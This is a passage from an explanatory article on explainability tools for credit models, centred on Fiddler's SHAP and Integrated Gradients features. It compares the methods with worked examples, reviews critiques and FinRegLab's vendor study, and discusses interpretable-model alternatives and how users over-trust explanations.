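where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), as Shapley values do with a single reference. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough in practice, even for large networks.

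The two methods can still divide the same difference differently. For example, if f = x₁x₂², the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), then f rises from 0 to 1. With Shapley values, switching on the first feature leaves f at 0, and switching on the second raises it to 1. Each feature is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets one-half. Integrated Gradients raises both features together, so both equal α at every point. The gradient for x₁ is x₂², or α², which integrates to one-third. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, or 2α², which integrates to two-thirds.

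Shapley values use only the four combinations of 0 and 1, where x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ are equal, so squaring x₂ does not change them. Squaring x₂ does change the Integrated Gradients result, but that does not make its split of one-third and two-thirds the true answer. In a similar example, Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference for one method's result over the other's "somewhat subjective". The differences may not matter much in practice. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, a 2022 study from the bank Wells Fargo, Feng, Zhou and colleagues proved that the two methods agree whenever a model adds up smooth effects of single features. In their simulations with neural networks, the gaps were not very large.

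The bigger difference is which models each method can handle. Integrated Gradients requires a prediction that changes without jumps and has a gradient almost everywhere. Neural networks and logistic regression qualify, but boosted trees do not, because their predictions stay flat and then jump, for example when income passes $45,000. The gradients are zero on both sides of the jump, so they don't reflect it. Feng and colleagues recommended Shapley values with a single reference for tables of data because tree models are so common there. Fiddler advised using Integrated Gradients where a model has gradients that the user can access, and a Shapley method otherwise, as for lenders with boosted trees.

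Gade described the company's approach more simply in AIM Research's *Unlocking AI for All*, an interview from about 2024. He said Fiddler treats the model as a black box and uses "game-theoretic algorithms to ask counterfactual questions." That fits the Shapley methods, which require only the model's predictions for chosen inputs. Integrated Gradients also requires the model's gradients.

### What users saw

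In May 2020, the database company SingleStore (2020) published *Explainable Churn Analysis with SingleStore and Fiddler*, a walk-through of Fiddler's product. In its example, a model gave a telephone customer a 75% chance of leaving. Fiddler's dashboard listed the top five reasons: she had been a customer for only four months, she had no online security package, her contract ran month to month, she had no technical support, and she paid $76 a month. An account manager could then change the inputs and see a new prediction. Adding technical support and cutting the bill to $60 lowered the predicted chance of leaving to 40%.

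The walk-through called the reasons "causal drivers", which goes too far because the drop to 40% shows only how the model behaves. If customers who buy technical support tend to be those who already planned to stay, giving it to this customer may not keep her. The what-if tool let users search by hand for changes that would alter a prediction, which is a simple form of counterfactual explanation.

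Users could also edit text. Taly, Aalok Shanbhag and a Facebook researcher demonstrated this in an undated post for Fiddler, then called Fiddler Labs. They used Integrated Gradients on a model that detects toxic comments and gave it the sentence "that man is so silly". The method attributed most of the toxicity to "silly" and some to "man". When they replaced "man" with "boy", it attributed even more to "boy" than it had to "man". This prompted them to search the dataset, where they found that about a third of the comments containing "boy" were toxic, against about a seventh of those containing "man". They warned that this was not hard proof of how the model worked.

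Fiddler's *Introducing Slice and Explain™* announced another feature, which let users start with explanations for a whole dataset and narrow them down to a group. SingleStore's example was customers who had joined recently. In April 2021 Fiddler previewed an extension to deep-learning models that combine tables with other kinds of data, such as sequences of events.

It is less clear how much of Merrick and Taly's advice reached customers in these years. Fiddler's current documentation cites their paper and describes a method, Fiddler SHAP, that compares an input with a set of references and makes it possible to compute confidence intervals and find clusters. But the undated post on choosing a method mentions only SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and SingleStore's walk-through describes neither intervals nor a choice of comparison group. Speed may have been an obstacle. Fiddler's head of product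 marketing told Martin that some customers wanted explanations within milliseconds. Even for a model with five features, an exact comparison with 100 references needs up to 3,200 predictions.

The current documentation also states that a feature with no effect on the prediction gets zero credit, and that features that share information split the credit for its effect. These statements cannot both be true for the company that hires only men, because lifting ability has no effect on that model's score but shares information with sex. According to the documentation, Fiddler SHAP uses KernelSHAP, which would give lifting ability zero credit.

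## What the explanations leave out and how they performed in tests

Gade himself conceded to Vanian in June 2021 that it was still often hard to explain how AI systems make their predictions. He added that anonymised data makes some tests for bias harder, such as checking whether a model works less well for people of colour than for white people. Facebook still had a disinformation problem after his team's work there, and he described the problem as "beyond technology", putting it down to product, community and policy.

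Lecue, Gade and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI in Industry*, set aside part of a conference tutorial for the challenges of explaining models at scale. In a similar tutorial, Gade, Geyik and colleagues from Fiddler, LinkedIn and Amazon promised to identify open problems based on their experience in areas such as hiring, lending and fraud detection.

*Counterfactual Explanations vs. Attribution Based Explanations*, by Gade's employees Shanbhag and Taly, gives more detail on the problems with both kinds of explanation that Fiddler offered. A counterfactual explanation should give the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, but someone has to define "smallest". It isn't obvious whether $5,000 more income is a smaller change than 20 more points of credit score. Searching for that change is also slow. For boosted trees, finding any change that produces a given result is NP-complete,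 which means no known method is fast in every case.

The change must also be possible in real life. Shanbhag and Taly gave the example of an applicant who needs a higher income. If she gets it by moving to a better-paid job, her time in her current job goes back to zero, and the model may reject her again for that reason.

Another problem with attributions, besides the choice of reference input, is that a tiny change to the input can alter them even when the prediction stays the same. Other researchers had called this a flaw in attribution methods, but Shanbhag and Taly thought it might only reflect the model's inner workings.

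The two kinds of explanation can also point to different features. Suppose a lender requires a credit score above 650 and an income above $20,000, and an applicant falls short on both. She has to raise both to get the loan, but when she is compared with an accepted applicant, Shapley values assign half of the refusal to each feature, which might suggest that raising one would get her halfway to approval. A record of missed payments may get a large attribution although she can do nothing about it. A counterfactual explanation may suggest changing a feature with hardly any attribution. If most accepted applicants have no capital gains, having none explains little of the difference between them and her, but some capital gains might still get her the loan.

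### Bias in a model that never receives sex

Suppose a lender approves everyone who has spent at least five years in their current job. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and 600 of the men and 400 of the women qualify. All 2,000 explanations correctly give time in the job as the reason, and none mentions sex. An auditor could read them all and miss that the lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women.

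Fiddler AI's *Fiddler for Lending and Trading* advertises several measures that compare groups directly. Demographic parity compares the two approval rates. Disparate impact is usually one rate divided by the other, which is 0.67 here. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. This is harder to calculate because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Fiddler did not rely on explanations alone to detect bias. It released a separate Bias Detector in 2021, according to Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI shifts into high gear*.

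All these measures require the lender to know or estimate each applicant's sex or race, which is why Gade's remark about anonymised data matters. Explanations become useful once the lender has found a gap. Here they would show that time in the job causes it, and the lender could then ask whether time in the job predicts repayment well enough to justify the gap. The answer is harder to find when a model spreads the same information over dozens of features.

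### A high score for an irrelevant feature

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) objected to Shapley values in principle. They calculated the values exactly, so there was no sampling error. Their example is a decision tree with four on-or-off features, here called A, B, C and D. It returns 1 if A is off and exactly one of the others is on, and 0 otherwise.

When all four features are off, the tree returns 0. The values of B, C and D guarantee that result whether A is on or off, so Marques-Silva and Huang call A irrelevant to this prediction. Yet A gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each.

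This happens because the calculation also covers cases where the values of B, C and D are unknown. Three of the 16 possible inputs produce a 1, and A is off in all three. Learning only that A is off therefore doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes-or-no features, except the two whose output never changes. In 62% of the 65,534 functions, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one input. They concluded that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed".

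Their figures are lower when counted by prediction. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of roughly a million predictions, and ranked first in fewer than 0.2%. Most of these functions also do not resemble a trained credit model, and the calculation treats every input as equally likely. Merrick and Taly's advice to choose the reference input would have avoided the error in the worked example. If the reference is any of the three inputs that produce a 1, A gets a score of zero, because it is off in both the reference and the input being explained. But ordinary SHAP software does not make users choose a reference this way, and a 10% error rate would be serious in refusal letters.

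The two critics initially rejected the scores, but in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), written with Olivier Létoffé, they proposed a new definition that avoids all the known misleading cases.

### Seven companies and 3,000 refused applicants

A formal counterexample cannot show how often commercial tools mislead a lender. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested such tools on credit models built from real data. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, ran the study with two professors from Stanford's business school. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, the first version came out in April 2022 and the update in July 2023.

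Outsiders cannot tell how Fiddler performed because Blattner and colleagues replaced the companies' names with labels and changed the labels between parts of the study. Only five companies gave reasons for refusals, and Fiddler may not have been one of them. Four of the five used SHAP, as Fiddler's product did, but that is not enough to identify Fiddler.

The data came from one of the three big American credit bureaus and covered 2009 to 2017. Blattner and colleagues selected people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012, and built four models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used all 652. The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the predicted risk was above 10%, and gave every company the same 3,000 refused applicants.

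For each refused applicant, the companies named the four features most responsible for the refusal. Nobody knew which features were actually responsible, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests of fidelity, meaning whether the named features mattered to the model. First, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused one on those four features. If the model accepted this neighbour, something else must have caused the refusal. Then they changed the four features, mostly in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the model approved the application. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen features.

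| How the four features were chosen | Two large models: neighbours accepted | Two large models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool scores low on the first test and high on the second. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. On the large models, LIME did little better than chance, while SHAP clearly picked out features that mattered. On the logistic regression, LIME beat SHAP in the second test.

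How a tool used SHAP also affected the results. One company and one free version ranked features by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so a feature that had helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusal. With these tools, the large models accepted 15% to 24% of the neighbours, compared with 6% or fewer with the tools that counted only increases in risk.

The neighbour test can give a wrong explanation a perfect score. Merrick and Taly's moving company hires every man and ignores lifting ability, but all the good lifters are men. If a tool identified lifting ability as the reason for hiring one of them, it would score perfectly, because the company would also have hired every neighbour. The second test would reveal the mistake, because changing lifting ability doesn't change the model's decision. SHAP's results on the large models are convincing because it did well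 on both tests. Changing the features it identified also had more effect than changing the four features most closely correlated with them.

Changing the four features SHAP identified led to approval for only about one applicant in eight. Some applicants were far above the 10% limit, and a model with 652 features spreads its reasons across many of them. It may use payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features, so changing one of them does little. Lenders usually group such features into a broader reason before they write to an applicant. Blattner and colleagues could not test that step because the credit bureau had made them hide many of the features' names. Their study therefore covers the explanations that lenders would use to prepare adverse action notices, but not the notices themselves.

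### Different tools, different reasons

The tools did worse on consistency. On the large models, two SHAP tools of the better kind agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four reasons for the same refusal, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. On the logistic regression, the SHAP tools agreed on 2.4 and the LIME tools on 1.1.

Blattner and colleagues seem to overstate how much good tools agree when similar features count as one. They wrote that much of the disagreement disappears, but when they grouped features by what each one described, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement on the large models rose only from 1.8 to about 2.3. It reached 3.1 when they grouped features by type of loan, but with only four types, many matches were bound to occur.

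The same tool also gave different reasons when the model changed. Even in the best case, SHAP's reasons for the boosted trees and the large neural network overlapped by only 30%. These differences may be correct, since two models can refuse the same person for different reasons. But an applicant refused by two lenders could get different lists of reasons from the same credit file, and could not tell whether the models or the explanation software caused the difference.

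### The way back to approval

For the usability test, Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for a realistic way for each applicant to win approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. American law does not require this, though a counterfactual explanation is meant to provide it. Five companies answered for at least some of the models:

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes |
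|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

Some of the advice behind these averages was impractical. The most successful tool for the boosted trees got 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, but about half of these were larger than any one-year change in the data. The test supports Shanbhag and Taly's earlier warning about advice that is impossible to follow.

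The tests also confirmed that the two kinds of explanation name different features. For more than a third of the applicants the large models refused, the company's proposed changes included none of the four features it had given as reasons. Companies disagreed with one another even more. In over 80% of cases, two companies' proposed changes for the same applicant had nothing in common.

The study also tested two other uses that Gade had claimed for explanations. The results on maintenance supported him, as some tools identified features that accounted for much of the change in a model's predictions and performance when it received data from a different period. The results on bias were mixed. Some tools found features behind much of the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Blattner and colleagues had estimated the applicants' ethnicity from names and addresses. But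 when the researchers followed the companies' advice and dropped the few worst features, the models became much less accurate and barely fairer. Automated methods that searched for a fairer model during training did better.

FinRegLab summed up the findings as grounds for "cautious optimism". Some tools reliably identified important features even in complex models, but no tool was best at every task. A lender therefore cannot assume that a tool which works for refusal letters will also work for assessing fairness, and has to test it on its own model.

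### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should not be in this position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. She also wrote that simple, readable models often perform about as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful and well prepared. One of her examples was a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score used in American courts.

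Her first argument applies best to methods such as LIME, which build a simple copy of the model. An attribution doesn't try to reproduce the model, so it can be accurate and still leave most of the model out. The second argument is a bigger problem for Fiddler, because a lender with a readable model that predicts just as well needs Fiddler's explanations much less. Kenthapadi's (2022) slides for Fiddler instead presented accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off.

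The FinRegLab study offers a rough check. Given one person who defaulted and one who did not, the logistic regression ranked the defaulter as riskier 82% of the time, and the boosted trees did so 87% of the time. That supports Kenthapadi. However, four of the companies also submitted six models of their own, including one that used only 20 features and was designed to be easier to interpret. The results don't show which score belongs to this model, but the worst of the six scored 84%, so it closed nearly half of the gap or more. Its inner workings are secret, and it may not be readable enough for Rudin. But Blattner and colleagues spent little time preparing features by hand, and Rudin would expect more of that work to close the rest of the gap.

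Nobody can yet follow Rudin's advice with a large language model, because no one knows how to build a readable one that works as well. Researchers at Anthropic tried another approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of one of the company's Claude models with a more readable substitute and traced which internal components led to an answer. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warned that the substitute might work differently from the original, which is close to Rudin's general complaint about explanations.

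### What people do with explanations

An accurate explanation can still mislead someone who reads too much into it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues interviewed and surveyed data scientists using two popular tools, one of them SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. Gade expected people like them to use explanations to find faults in models.

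In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied people who made decisions with an AI system's advice and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A loan officer who reacted the same way would accept more of the model's wrong recommendations.

Readable models do not necessarily solve this problem. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do. But they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.
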